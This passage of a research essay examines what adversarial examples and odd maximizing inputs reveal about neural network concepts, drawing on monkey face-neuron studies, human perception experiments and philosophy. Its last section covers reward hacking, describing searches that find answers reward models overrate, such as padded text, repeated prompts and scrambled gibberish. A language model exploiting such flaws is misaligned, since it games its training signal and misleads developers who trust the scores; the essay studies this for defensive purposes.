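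Fooling more accurate networks required larger changes (accuracy and attack size had a correlation of 0.70), but the changes matched the human maps less well (−0.53). The average match was 0.38 for a network with 78.98% accuracy and −0.15 for the most accurate network, at 89.57%, so attacks on the latter tended to fall on parts that people had not found useful. The most accurate network also withstood changes about as large as adversarially trained ResNets did, while being about 22% more accurate. This suggests that better training and more data can provide some robustness without the usual loss of accuracy, although attacks of only three steps may have overestimated the change needed to fool this network.

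The trend fits the alien-concept reading, because accuracy rose as the sensitive cues moved away from the ones people use. It also fits the wrong-concept reading, because a network that relies on the background would show the same pattern and do well on ImageNet photographs. The maps record where people look, so comparing a network with them cannot show whether it uses a faint but real texture or a shortcut. Newer designs may also explain part of the trend, since vision transformers tolerated larger changes than convolutional networks but matched the maps less well.

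Adversarially trained networks were a partial exception to this pattern. Attacks on them required large changes and matched the human maps moderately well, but still altered the background at least as much as the object. These networks were also relatively inaccurate. Linsley and colleagues got better results with the neural harmonizer, which penalizes a network during training when its gradient differs from the human map for a photograph. Attacks on the resulting networks matched the maps better than attacks on any other network. A ResNet-50 trained this way was 14% more accurate than an adversarially trained one, though it tolerated smaller changes (14.7 against 24.0 on average). The method required human maps for nearly 200,000 photographs, which provide far more detailed human judgment than a single value of $\varepsilon$.

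## Whether human and monkey vision has strange maximizing inputs too

Linsley and colleagues judged networks by how closely they match people. Testing people the way researchers test networks is harder, because no one can compute a brain's gradient. But if brains that clearly have the concept of a face also respond strongly to odd images, then an odd maximizing input alone doesn't show that a network has the wrong concept. So some researchers have searched for such images while recording from neurons, and others have made images to fool a network and then shown them to people.

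### Images evolved for monkey face neurons

Monkeys have neurons in a brain region called the inferior temporal cortex that fire more for faces than for other objects. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, asked whether these neurons respond to faces as a category or to visual features that usually accompany faces. They counted a neuron as a face neuron if

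$$\frac{r_f-r_n}{r_f+r_n}>0.5$$

where $r_f$ and $r_n$ are its average responses to faces and to other objects, with background firing subtracted. A neuron that fires three times as much for faces as for other objects scores exactly 0.5.

The XDream search does not need a gradient or a model of the neuron. It starts with noise images. A network generates each new set of images, the monkey looks at them, and a genetic algorithm keeps and varies the ones that made the neuron fire most. The 39 images it produced for face neurons drove those neurons about as strongly as photographs of faces did. One neuron fired 26 spikes per second above background for human faces and 64 for the images evolved for it.

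People then saw each image for 200 milliseconds. Some said whether it contained a face, and others rated its "faceness" from 1 to 5.

| Picture | Average faceness | Answered "yes, a face" |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 4.9 | 94% |
| Photographs of faces, redrawn by the generator | 3.1 | 84% |
| Images evolved for face neurons | 1.6 | 19% |
| Images evolved for other neurons | 1.4 | 11% |
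| Photographs of other objects | 1.2 | 5% |

The generator could produce a recognizable face when it redrew photographs, so its painterly style does not fully explain the low ratings. When people described the images from face neurons in one word of their choice, the most common answer was "monkey" (14%), and only 4% wrote "face".

Among natural pictures, the neurons fired more for those that people rated as more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44. But they fired far more for the evolved images than the ratings would predict. A researcher who had tested only natural pictures could reasonably have called these cells face detectors. However, monkeys may see faces in images where people do not, and some of the tests, such as describing an image in a word, are not feasible with monkeys.

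How strange the image looks also depends on the generator. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) ran two searches at once for the same neuron, one using a generator that tends to produce textures and the other using one that produces realistic objects. For one neuron in the posterior inferior temporal cortex, the first search ended with a brown curved surface and the second with a bird-like creature on grass. The neuron fired about equally for both. In the 61 sessions from this area in which both searches succeeded, the average final responses were almost identical (0.821 and 0.820 on a normalized scale).

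The bird's neck had the same curved edge as the brown surface, and Wang and Ponce think these neurons respond to such local patterns wherever they occur. Alternatively, superposition may make one neuron respond to unrelated things. The regions that best predicted a neuron's response tended to be in similar places in its two images, but the typical correlation was only 0.13, compared with about zero for images from different neurons. This supports the local-pattern explanation but doesn't rule out superposition.

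### What a neuron prefers and what the animal judges

A monkey may not mistake an object for a face just because one of its face neurons fires strongly, since no single neuron determines what the monkey sees. Suppose the monkey's judgment depends on the average firing rate of 100 face neurons, and a face raises each neuron's rate by 26 spikes per second. An image that raises one neuron's rate by 64 and leaves the others unchanged raises the average by only 0.64. An evolved image would probably excite some of the other neurons too, but the monkey could still tell it from a face by the pattern across all of them. Bardon and colleagues accept that single neurons may respond to features while the population represents the category.

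The closest counterpart of a face neuron in a classifier is an internal unit, so the monkey results are a good reason not to infer a wrong concept from a unit's strange maximizing input. They are a much weaker reason not to infer one from a strange input that maximizes the "cat" logit, because the logits determine the network's answer. The human counterpart of that answer is what a person reports, and people said that the images evolved for face neurons contained no face about four times out of five.

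Images optimized for a whole brain area look more ordinary. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) reports that images optimized for the predicted response of the human face area contained recognizable parts of faces. In the two people whose results it gives, these images raised the area's measured response more than images optimized for other areas did. The face-like stimuli in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* fit this pattern, although the responses reported there are a model's predictions. An area's response pools many neurons, so a search may gain little from the quirks of any one of them. But both searches ran through artificial networks, which may also have shaped the images.

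Small changes to ordinary photographs can also make neurons fire very fast. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) fitted a network to recordings from a few sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex and used it to design a separate perturbation for each photograph. They showed the monkey the altered photographs the next day. The changes were nearly invisible to people. One site had fired between 54 and 294 spikes per second for the original photographs and averaged 514 for the altered ones, while nearby sites hardly changed. Across a wider set of goals, the effect was real but smaller than the network had predicted. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze steady, so we can't tell from the recordings whether the photographs looked different to them.

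Similar tests on human brains are harder to find. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) applies imperceptible perturbations to networks fitted to human brain scans, but notes that their effect on actual brain responses is unknown.

### Larger perturbations that change what people report

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested how people label photographs that were perturbed to change a ResNet-50's answer. The ResNet-50 was either an ordinary network or one trained to resist small perturbations. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine labels, such as "dog", "frog" or "crab". The largest perturbations in the main comparison had an L2 size of 30. Random changes of that size do not affect people's answers, and two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130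 apart.

Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With perturbations from a network adversarially trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the perturbations targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a photograph of the target class, within the same budget, had no effect. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds barely changed the results.

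The method also worked from other starting points. People chose the target class 55% of the time when the search began with photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% of the time when it began with uniform noise, although the pictures made from noise were unconvincing for some classes. People were still harder to mislead than networks. Disrupting their answers as often as a second robust network's took a perturbation about twice as large.

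It is debatable whether these people made a mistake. An L2 change of 30, spread evenly, moves every color value by about 20 steps on the 8-bit scale, and the search can concentrate the change where it matters most. If a picture of a dog gains the outline and skin of a frog, "frog" may be a reasonable answer. Gaziv and colleagues describe such perturbations as undetected "bugs" in human vision, but there is no standard for the right answer apart from what people say. The result shows that L2 distance is a poor guide to how different two pictures look, since one change of size 30 doesn't affect people's answers and another changes them from "dog" to "frog".

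*Ironing Out the Squiggles* treats the study as a sign that robust networks come close to seeing the same animals as people do. But Reznik and colleagues found that robust networks agreed with people at a rate close to chance, which is a reason for caution. For each picture made to get different labels from two networks, ten people chose which of the two labels fitted better. Each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target it. On the pictures that all ten people labeled the same way, agreement ranged from 45.3% to 54.5%.

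The four networks' overall figures had to average 50%, because the two networks always gave opposite answers and each person's answer matched exactly one of them. A single network could still have scored higher. In the researchers' simulation, a network that divided up the pictures as people do scored about 86%. Another comparison, without this constraint, used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with a given person 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust networks can therefore find some changes that matter to people but still often disagree with them elsewhere.

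The comparison also favors people, because researchers can attack a network directly but can test a person only with attacks made for networks, which may not transfer. Nakkiran's attacks on one network rarely fooled closely related networks, so a person could similarly have weaknesses that other people don't share and that no existing experiment would find. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) comes somewhat closer to targeting individuals. It uses images near networks' category boundaries, on which people disagree, and adjusts a network to one person's answers before choosing images to steer that person. The adjustment improved the network's predictions by only about 2%.

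### Smaller perturbations that bias a choice

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made attacks against ten networks at once, after adding a layer that imitates how the eye blurs images away from the center of gaze. Each of 38 participants saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of a high-contrast pattern to interrupt further processing. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The L-infinity budget was 32/255, large enough for people to notice.

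People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on pictures with the same perturbation added upside down, so the added noise alone does not explain the effect. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design and gives the increase as 4 to 9 percentage points. In another condition, neither label was right. For example, participants might see an airplane perturbed toward "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. In all three pairs of classes, they chose the label favored by the attack more than half the time, which suggests that the perturbations contained something specific to the target class.

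Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the perturbations to between 2 and 16 steps of the 8-bit scale. In one experiment, people saw two versions of the same photograph, one perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck", and chose which looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck. A general preference for the sharper or cleaner picture would not produce the right answer to both questions. At 2 steps, people chose the version perturbed toward the named class 52% of the time. A network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

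The effect on people is tiny but statistically reliable, with nearly 400 participants. It need not conflict with Gaziv and colleagues' failure to influence people using an ordinary network. Gaziv and colleagues asked people to name a picture, and Veerabadran and colleagues also found few errors on that task, even at 16 steps. A faint cue can affect which of two nearly identical pictures people choose without changing what they think the pictures show.

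This slightly complicates the alien-concept reading, since people seem to share some of the networks' sensitivity to these cues. But people may be responding to fairly ordinary visual structure. When they compared attacks from two types of network, they preferred those from vision transformers, whose perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely. The experiments do not show that people respond to the faint textures Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

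### Guessing the label a network gave

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people 48 of the patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved, which were supposed to mean nothing to humans, and asked them to guess which of two labels a network had given each one. People chose correctly 74% of the time when the other label was random. They also did better than chance with eight images that looked like television static. When the choice was among all 48 labels, 88% of participants beat chance, and the result was similar when the question was simply "What is this?".

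Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the 88% is the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance, not the share of answers that matched the network's. Someone guessing among 48 labels would match the network on one of the 48 images on average, so anyone with two matches counted as agreeing with it. Average agreement was only about 10%, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on half of the images. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance.

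Dujmović and colleagues also tested whether people were using superficial clues. For an image with a bright orange curve that the network had labeled "volcano", they offered people "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives, all of which could contain such a curve. Over ten images with alternatives chosen this way, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. The network was more than 99% confident of its label with all 1,000 classes available.

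Both papers can be right about their data. People see an orange curve and can work out that it suits "volcano" better than "penguin", but they don't identify a volcano from the curve alone, as the network does. Some evolved images therefore contain real cues to the class that people can see, but this is weak evidence that the network's concept resembles the human one.

### Looking again

Most of the effects on people shrink when people have more time or a less restrictive question. Elsayed and colleagues report that their perturbations generally did not change people's answers when there was no time limit. In Veerabadran and colleagues' untimed version of the cat-and-dog test, the attack raised the error rate only from 8.9% to 13.5%, and part of that increase may have come from the perturbation covering useful details.

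One possible reason is that the visual cortex has many more feedback connections than forward ones, while the networks in these experiments mostly pass information forward once. A brief, interrupted glimpse gives feedback little time to act. Wang and Ponce's recordings fit this idea. In the posterior inferior temporal cortex, the optimized textures produced a stronger response than the optimized objects between 50 and 90 milliseconds after an image appeared, but the objects produced the stronger response from about 110 milliseconds. However, Elsayed and colleagues point out that people with unlimited time might be just as vulnerable to some other attack, and that attacks made on feedforward networks may not work on them.

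Longer viewing did not protect people from Gaziv and colleagues' larger perturbations, but the longest viewing time was 800 milliseconds, and participants had to pick one of nine labels. Someone free to study the picture and describe it could say that it is a photograph of a dog with a frog painted faintly over it, or that it is not a photograph of anything. An ordinary classifier cannot give such answers. In the experiments on networks, the closest equivalent is Nguyen and colleagues' extra class for unrecognizable images.

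## Deciding between a wrong concept, an alien concept and an artifact

Whether a classifier that can only choose a label has the concept of a dog depends on what having a concept requires. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, so Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, starts from what concepts let people do. Someone who has a concept can tell fairly reliably which things it applies to and can use it to perform certain tasks. Having a concept is also a matter of degree, since a child may be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones.

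### Three standards for having a concept

Disputes over strange maximizing inputs involve three standards for having a concept. By the most lenient, a network has the concept of a cat if it classifies ordinary photographs as people do. A stricter standard requires this for every picture that people can judge, including drawings, altered photographs and static. The third requires the network to base its answers on the properties that make something a cat.

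A network can meet the lenient standard but fail the other two. Freiesleben imagines one that distinguishes sweaters from shoes. It might use the object's shape, which defines the class; features that suggest the class and that people also use, such as shoelaces; a texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore; or a coincidental pattern in the dataset, such as the background. Suppose it uses only knitted texture. It will label nearly every photograph in a clothing catalog correctly, but it will label a knitted slipper a sweater, although anyone can see that it is a slipper. Being knitted also doesn't make something a sweater, since scarves are knitted too. Critics who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether the network's concept is wrong or accurate but alien.

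Goodfellow and colleagues' comparison with a Potemkin village assumes that a network should agree with people everywhere, as does *Ironing Out the Squiggles* when it calls a network's success on bird photographs a façade. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) argues that networks' collapse on imperceptibly changed images leaves the claim of human-like object recognition "in tatters". A network with an accurate but alien concept would also lack human-like recognition, so this conclusion doesn't establish that the network's concept is wrong.

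Both of the stricter standards are hard to apply. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list will give static a label that people would reject, whatever it has learned, because the list has no "none of these" option. The defining properties of a cat are biological, and photographs don't show them. People too recognize cats by their looks, but they know that a lifelike toy is not a cat.

Buckner (2021), in *Comparative Bias in the Science of Machine Behaviour*, makes a related distinction between resembling a duck and looking as if it is a duck. An inkblot can resemble a duck without anyone thinking it is one. Buckner suggests that networks may judge resemblance much as people do but have no way to draw this distinction. Young children and adult chimpanzees also find it difficult, and nobody trained the networks to make it. This would explain how networks label some of the patterned images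 that Nguyen and colleagues evolved. It explains fewer of them than Buckner assumed, because people who had many labels to choose from seldom picked the same label as the network. It also doesn't explain faint perturbations, which look nothing like the target class to people.

Freiesleben's own objection is that networks give real cues the wrong importance. Even if the texture of a panda's fur looked typical of gibbons, the animal's shape should outweigh it. People with more pets may be more likely to repay their loans, but buying a bird does not make anyone more creditworthy. A lending model that approves an applicant for buying one misuses a real correlation. But as the 10,000-pixel example showed, training for accuracy does not push a network to rank cues by what people consider important.

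### Concepts and their stand-ins

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, proposes a middle position. For Boge, a concept need only be a fairly stable representation that its owner can revise and combine with others. By a similar test, the parrot Alex had concepts of color and shape, because he could answer whether unfamiliar objects matched in color or shape. A functional concept proxy functions as a concept in one set of tasks but fails to in some task outside that set.

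Boge's main example comes from physics. Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a network to pick out simulated particle collisions involving a hypothetical new particle. When they reweighted the data so that the particle's mass no longer helped identify these collisions, the network did no better than guessing. The network had evidently been using information about mass. But it had nothing that corresponded to a particle or a collision, so Boge credits it with only a proxy for the concept of mass.

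This definition fits image classifiers well. Li and colleagues found that the fragile cues of networks trained with labels were of little use to networks trained in other ways, as expected of a proxy. The definition's weakness is that human recognition also fails in some cases, such as when people see a picture for only a fifteenth of a second. Whether a failure reveals a mere proxy therefore depends on which tasks we think a concept should cover, which is again a choice among standards.

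### Real patterns and products of the camera

A cue can predict a label without being a property of the thing in the picture. According to Buckner, researchers had assumed that whatever a network detects must be either signal or noise, and overlooked patterns added by an instrument or a processing method. A lens flare, for example, shows the sun's position and brightness, but its shape depends as much on the lens as on the sun. Such processing artifacts differ from artifacts produced by the search for a maximizing input.

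In another example, sunlight flickering through the trees of one German forest reliably gave Buckner a migraine aura, a jagged shape that drifts across the field of view. That year, the aura was a perfect sign that Buckner was cycling through that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest.

A pattern is not necessarily an artifact just because people can't see it. Many birds have four kinds of color receptor where most people have three, so plumage that looks plain to us may have strong, real contrasts that birds can see.

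Protein folding may be a scientific example of a real but hidden pattern. The first time the network AlphaFold entered a competition to predict protein shapes, it beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner cites later work suggesting that such success might depend on "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns spread along the whole protein chain. Buckner supposes these resemble non-robust features, since they predict well but people cannot grasp them. If so, a biologist who dismissed them as errors would lose something valuable.

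A compression trace shows the opposite possibility. Suppose half the photographs in a training set show cats, and 80% of the cat photographs but only 20% of the others come from a website that compresses its files heavily. JPEG compression divides a picture into eight-by-eight-pixel blocks and can leave a faint grid along their edges. A feature that equals $+1$ when the grid is there and $-1$ when it isn't has a correlation of 0.6 with the label "cat". A small perturbation can add or remove the grid, so the feature fits Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful, non-robust feature. It correctly classifies 80% of new photographs from the same websites, but only 50% of photographs that all come from one camera.

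A classifier can also rely on a visible cue. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes one, reported by Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019, that recognized horses almost perfectly because many of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. The paper compares it to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Hans gave wrong answers when the questioner did not know the right one, which showed that he was reading the questioner's posture. This test exposed Hans because it separated the cue from the answer, whereas high accuracy would never have revealed the cue in either case.

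### What a theory of artifacts would need

The definition of a useful feature does not distinguish the protein pattern from the compression grid, so Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of where such patterns come from. The theory would classify the inscrutable features and link each kind to the choices that produce it, as engineers have done for the checkerboards in generated images. Buckner also recommends triangulation, a method from sociology in which researchers ask the same question of the data in several ways. A feature that appears with many kinds of network is less likely to be an artifact of any one of them.

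Triangulation works better against some artifacts than others. Changing the network can expose a pattern that a particular design creates, but every network trained on the same photographs can learn the same compression grid, so exposing that artifact requires changing the data as well.

Buckner's last proposal is to intervene. If biologists used a fingerprint to predict what concentration of helper molecules would make a protein fold in a certain way, and the protein then folded that way, the fingerprint would be hard to dismiss as an artifact. By contrast, medicine that stops a migraine aura changes nothing in the forest. Buckner adds that some sciences may have to settle for less.

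The test needs adapting for photographs, because painting cat ears on a picture of a dog doesn't produce a cat either. A better test is to change the scene or the camera and check whether the cue remains. If the same cat photographed with another camera keeps its fur texture but loses the grid, the texture comes from the cat and the grid from the camera.

Whether a pattern counts as an artifact can depend on the purpose, even when we fully understand its origin. In the Gibbs phenomenon, a sum of smooth waves approximating a sudden jump overshoots by about 9% of the jump, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the edge without shrinking it. In a heartbeat recording, the overshoot helps to time the beats but gives the wrong voltage.

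Buckner relates this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far fits both "green" and "grue", yet we expect emeralds to stay green. Goodman concluded that the only thing in favor of "green" is our long habit of using it. W. V. Quine replied that evolution had tuned our sense of similarity to properties that helped our ancestors survive. Non-robust features fall outside this inherited sense, but Quine's reply does not show that they will stop being predictive, and he expected mature sciences to outgrow the inherited sense.

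Some non-robust features, such as Goh's contaminated mixtures, look as contrived as "grue". The visible cue in such a mixture predicts the label better than the mixture does, so Buckner sees little reason for science to keep the mixture. Ensembles of many weak cues are different because no single visible cue can replace them.

### How far the evidence favors features

The main evidence that adversarial examples mostly exploit real features is the mislabeling experiment with $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$, because bugs alone cannot explain its result. Nakkiran's attacks show that bugs also exist, but finding them required adding a term to the search, which suggests that ordinary attacks usually contain some features. Large, varied datasets should also reduce the overfitting behind Nakkiran's fragile black and white squares, without removing cues that truly predict the label.

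Work on kernels by Tsilivis and Kempe in 2022 adds a little evidence against the artifact explanation. A kernel machine labels a picture by its similarity to each training picture, and a very wide neural network behaves almost like one under certain conditions. Tsilivis and Kempe split the table of similarities between training pictures into separate features, some of which predict the label but look meaningless to people. These features come from the dataset and the similarity rule, so they cannot be an accident of one trained network. But real networks only approximate kernel machines and may not use the same features.

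The transfer of adversarial examples between models and the accuracy lost through adversarial training fit either view. The clearer gradients of robust networks also fit both, since a general restriction on what a network can learn might produce them even if every adversarial example were a bug.

Defenders of superposition reply that interference gives a good reason to expect bugs in networks of any size, and that the toy experiments still count as evidence despite a possible confounder. This reply is partly convincing, especially since Crawford and colleagues found mostly bugs at the smallest budgets. But the mislabeling experiment establishes that image networks learn useful cues that people can't see, and neither argument challenges that. It is less certain how much these cues contribute to a given attack.

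Even showing that maximizing inputs contain only predictive features would not decide whether they reflect a wrong concept, an alien concept or an artifact. If a compression grid appears mostly in the cat photos of a dataset, it is a predictive feature, but a network that treats it as a sign of cats has still learned something wrong.

### Five tests on one picture

Suppose a search that starts from noise finds an image with a "cat" logit of 40, when photographs of cats usually score about 12. The image looks like static, but it contains a fine striped texture, a faint grid with lines eight pixels apart, and a checkerboard that alternates from one pixel to the next. A researcher can measure how strongly each pattern appears in other images and apply five tests.

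| Test | Wrong concept | Alien concept | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization: does the pattern predict "cat" in new photographs from the same sources? | Yes for a shortcut in the data, no for one network's mistake | Yes | No |
| Transfer: does it raise the "cat" logit of separately trained networks? | Yes for a shared shortcut, no for one network's mistake | Yes | Weakly, and mostly in networks of similar design |
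| New optimizer: does it remain when the search method changes? | Yes, or another non-cat pattern replaces it | Yes | No |
| Different collection: does it predict "cat" in photographs from other sources and cameras? | No | Yes, unless the new cameras destroy it | No |
| Human recognition: do people see a cat in it? | No | No | No, but a better search may produce a visible cat |

Tests of generalization and transfer can't distinguish an alien concept from a shortcut, because a shortcut passes both. Using a different optimizer can't distinguish them either, but it helps identify patterns that the optimization created. However, an optimizer that favors smooth images, such as Direct Ascent Synthesis, can also hide real cues.

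Testing a cue on images collected differently is the only way to tell an alien concept from a shortcut. If the cue fails on the new images, it may have come from the old equipment, or the new equipment may have blurred a real cue. Mouton and colleagues note that they did not train their medical networks on degraded images, and that doing so might have narrowed the gap between robust and non-robust features. For tissue slides, the cleanest check would be to scan the same slides on two machines. The cue probably belongs to the tissue if it disappears only on the less sharp machine, but the first scanner probably added it if it disappears on an equally sharp one.

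Whether people see a cat in the static is the least helpful test for telling the three explanations apart, because we would expect people not to see one under any of them. Monkey face neurons also respond strongly to images in which people rarely see a face. A recognizable picture doesn't prove that the network has learned a human concept either. Freiesleben warns that people tend to look for familiar concepts in ambiguous pictures and may miss textures that influence the network more.

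If the picture came from an internal unit and not a logit, Freiesleben would also remove the unit and see whether the network gets worse at the task. Researchers matched up to 37 units of a ResNet to the concept "airplane", but they counted a unit as a match if its active region overlapped the labeled region by as little as 4%. In follow-up work, removing units lowered accuracy on individual classes by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case. *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (2022) concludes that our ability to identify concepts inside networks is severely limited.

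Each pattern in the imagined picture might give a different result. Suppose the striped texture is stronger in photographs of cats from every source, and every search method finds it. The texture then fits the alien-concept reading. The grid also appears when the search method changes, but it predicts "cat" only in photographs from the original websites, so the network has learned a shortcut. The checkerboard predicts nothing and disappears when the search shifts the picture at random, so it is an artifact.

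Removing the patterns one at a time would show roughly how much each contributes to the score. The logit might fall by 16 without the texture, by 9 without the grid and by 3 without the checkerboard. In a real network the effects would interact, so these drops would not simply add up. A single pattern might also be part real feature and part artifact, as when a search exaggerates a real texture by following an uneven gradient.

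Some disagreement would remain even if the picture contained nothing but the striped texture. The texture is a real sign of cats, but the network scores a sheet of it far above any photograph of a cat. That is plainly a mistake if the network has to agree with people on every picture they can judge, but not if it only has to agree with them on ordinary photographs. Further tests of the texture would not change either verdict.

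## What each reading implies for learning human values

A classifier that scores a sheet of striped fur above every photograph of a cat does little harm if nobody uses the score to choose pictures. Developers, however, do use learned scores to shape what a language model writes. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This is a form of value learning, and the answers with the highest scores are the reward model's maximizing inputs.

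Let $R(x,y)$ be the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The standard way to train the reward model is to minimize the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_\ell)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $y_w$ is the answer people preferred and $y_\ell$ the one they rejected. Only differences between scores matter. A lead of 1 point means the model predicts that people would prefer the answer 73% of the time, and a lead of 5 points means over 99%. The language model $\pi$ then learns to maximize

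$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[R(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

### A real cue before and after hard selection

Suppose a language model's answers average 300 words, with a standard deviation of 80. Longer answers tend to explain more, so length has a correlation of 0.6 with quality. Quality is measured in standard deviations from the average. A reward model has learned to score answers by length alone. It gives a 300-word answer a score of 0 and a 380-word answer a score of 1, and it picks the better of two random answers about 70% of the time.

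One answer in 1,000 is padded, meaning the language model repeats itself until it reaches 700 words. That length gives the answer a score of 5, but its quality is −3, worse than almost any ordinary answer. The table shows what happens when a developer generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

| Answers to choose from | Average score of the winner | Chance that the winner is padded | Average quality of the winner |
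|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 63% | −1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | over 99.9% | −3.0 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of 10 or 100 answers works well because longer answers do tend to be better, but choosing among 10,000 almost always produces a padded answer. The score rises with each increase in the number of answers, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

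On the wrong-concept reading, the reward model has learned length instead of quality, and it needs more varied data and labels. Comparisons between long padded answers and short good ones would separate length from quality. Ordinary data contain few of these comparisons, since only about one random pair in 500 includes a padded answer. The developer also may not know which comparisons to collect until someone finds the flaw.

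The alien-concept reading makes the problem harder. On this reading, the reward model predicts approval accurately, even on new answers, but uses cues that people would not endorse as reasons. Few people would call an answer better because it has 380 words. More data of the same kind will not remove this cue, since collecting ten times as many ordinary comparisons would only give a more precise estimate of the correlation of 0.6. The developer has to add something the comparisons lack, such as people's reasons for their choices or a rule about which differences should not count. Dropping a real cue may also make the reward model less accurate on ordinary answers, as it did for robust image classifiers. Length is easy to notice, but a cue spread over thousands of word choices could do the same damage without anyone finding it.

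If the strangeness is an artifact of the search, limiting or changing the search may be enough. The developer could stop at 100 answers, or rely on the penalty $\beta$. The language model that maximizes the penalized objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

which has the same form as the method that samples pictures from natural images weighted by a unit's activation. In the example, about 8% of answers are padded when $\beta=1$ and 75% when $\beta=0.5$. Someone still has to check the quality of the answers to find a safe value, because the score gives no warning. Limiting the search helps here although the reward model really has learned the wrong thing, so the success of a limit is poor evidence that the underlying concept is sound.

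### Searches for answers that reward models overrate

In 2025 and 2026, two groups trained language models to find answers that leading reward models score too highly. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, kept the answers within what a language model would write. Their search used the reward model under attack, $R_1$, and a second reward model, $R_2$. Whenever $R_1$ scored an answer above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt, the search earned

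$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)$$

and it earned much less otherwise. With $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, the search looked for answers that the second model scored very badly. Four people then compared the results with other answers, without knowing which method had produced them. The last two columns show how often they disagreed with the reward model's preference, first for this search and then for a language model trained on the score for three times as long as gave the best results.

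| Reward model | A flaw the search found | Search for overrated answers | Ordinary training, run too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | No punctuation | 79% | 18% |

The flaws differed from model to model. Attacks transferred weakly at best, and not at all between the two Nemotron models. This supports a version of the wrong-concept reading in which each reward model has its own mistakes. But the search is biased toward finding such mistakes, because $\lambda R_2$ has the same effect as the term Nakkiran used to keep sibling networks from being fooled. If two reward models share a cue, such as a preference for length, the search will tend to miss it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss answers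 that every reward model overrates, so their results provide little evidence about how common shared cues are.

The remedy that the wrong-concept reading recommends worked fairly well. The researchers added about 1,000 comparisons to the training data, each marking an ordinary answer as better than one the search had found, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the same search no longer succeeded. Language models trained with the new reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. Adding many more examples made things worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. The result covers only this kind of search.

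Another of their results shows the limits of a popular safeguard, distrusting an answer when two reward models disagree about it. In a test where a third model's score stood in for true quality, disagreement was almost unrelated to quality for ordinary answers (correlation −0.05) but strongly related for answers the search had found (−0.70). Disagreement can therefore help catch extreme cases, but it would add mostly noise to everyday training.

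In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed the restriction to readable text. A language model writes an answer as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fixed rule then replaces each token with another, so the reward model scores gibberish. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so the language model gradually learns to write text whose scrambled version scores well. The researchers set $\beta$ to zero, so nothing kept the search near its starting point.

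One of the two rules shuffles the vocabulary at random, and the other decodes one model's token numbers with a different model's vocabulary. The table gives average scores for two reward models on 100 prompts. The Llama-based model had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models.

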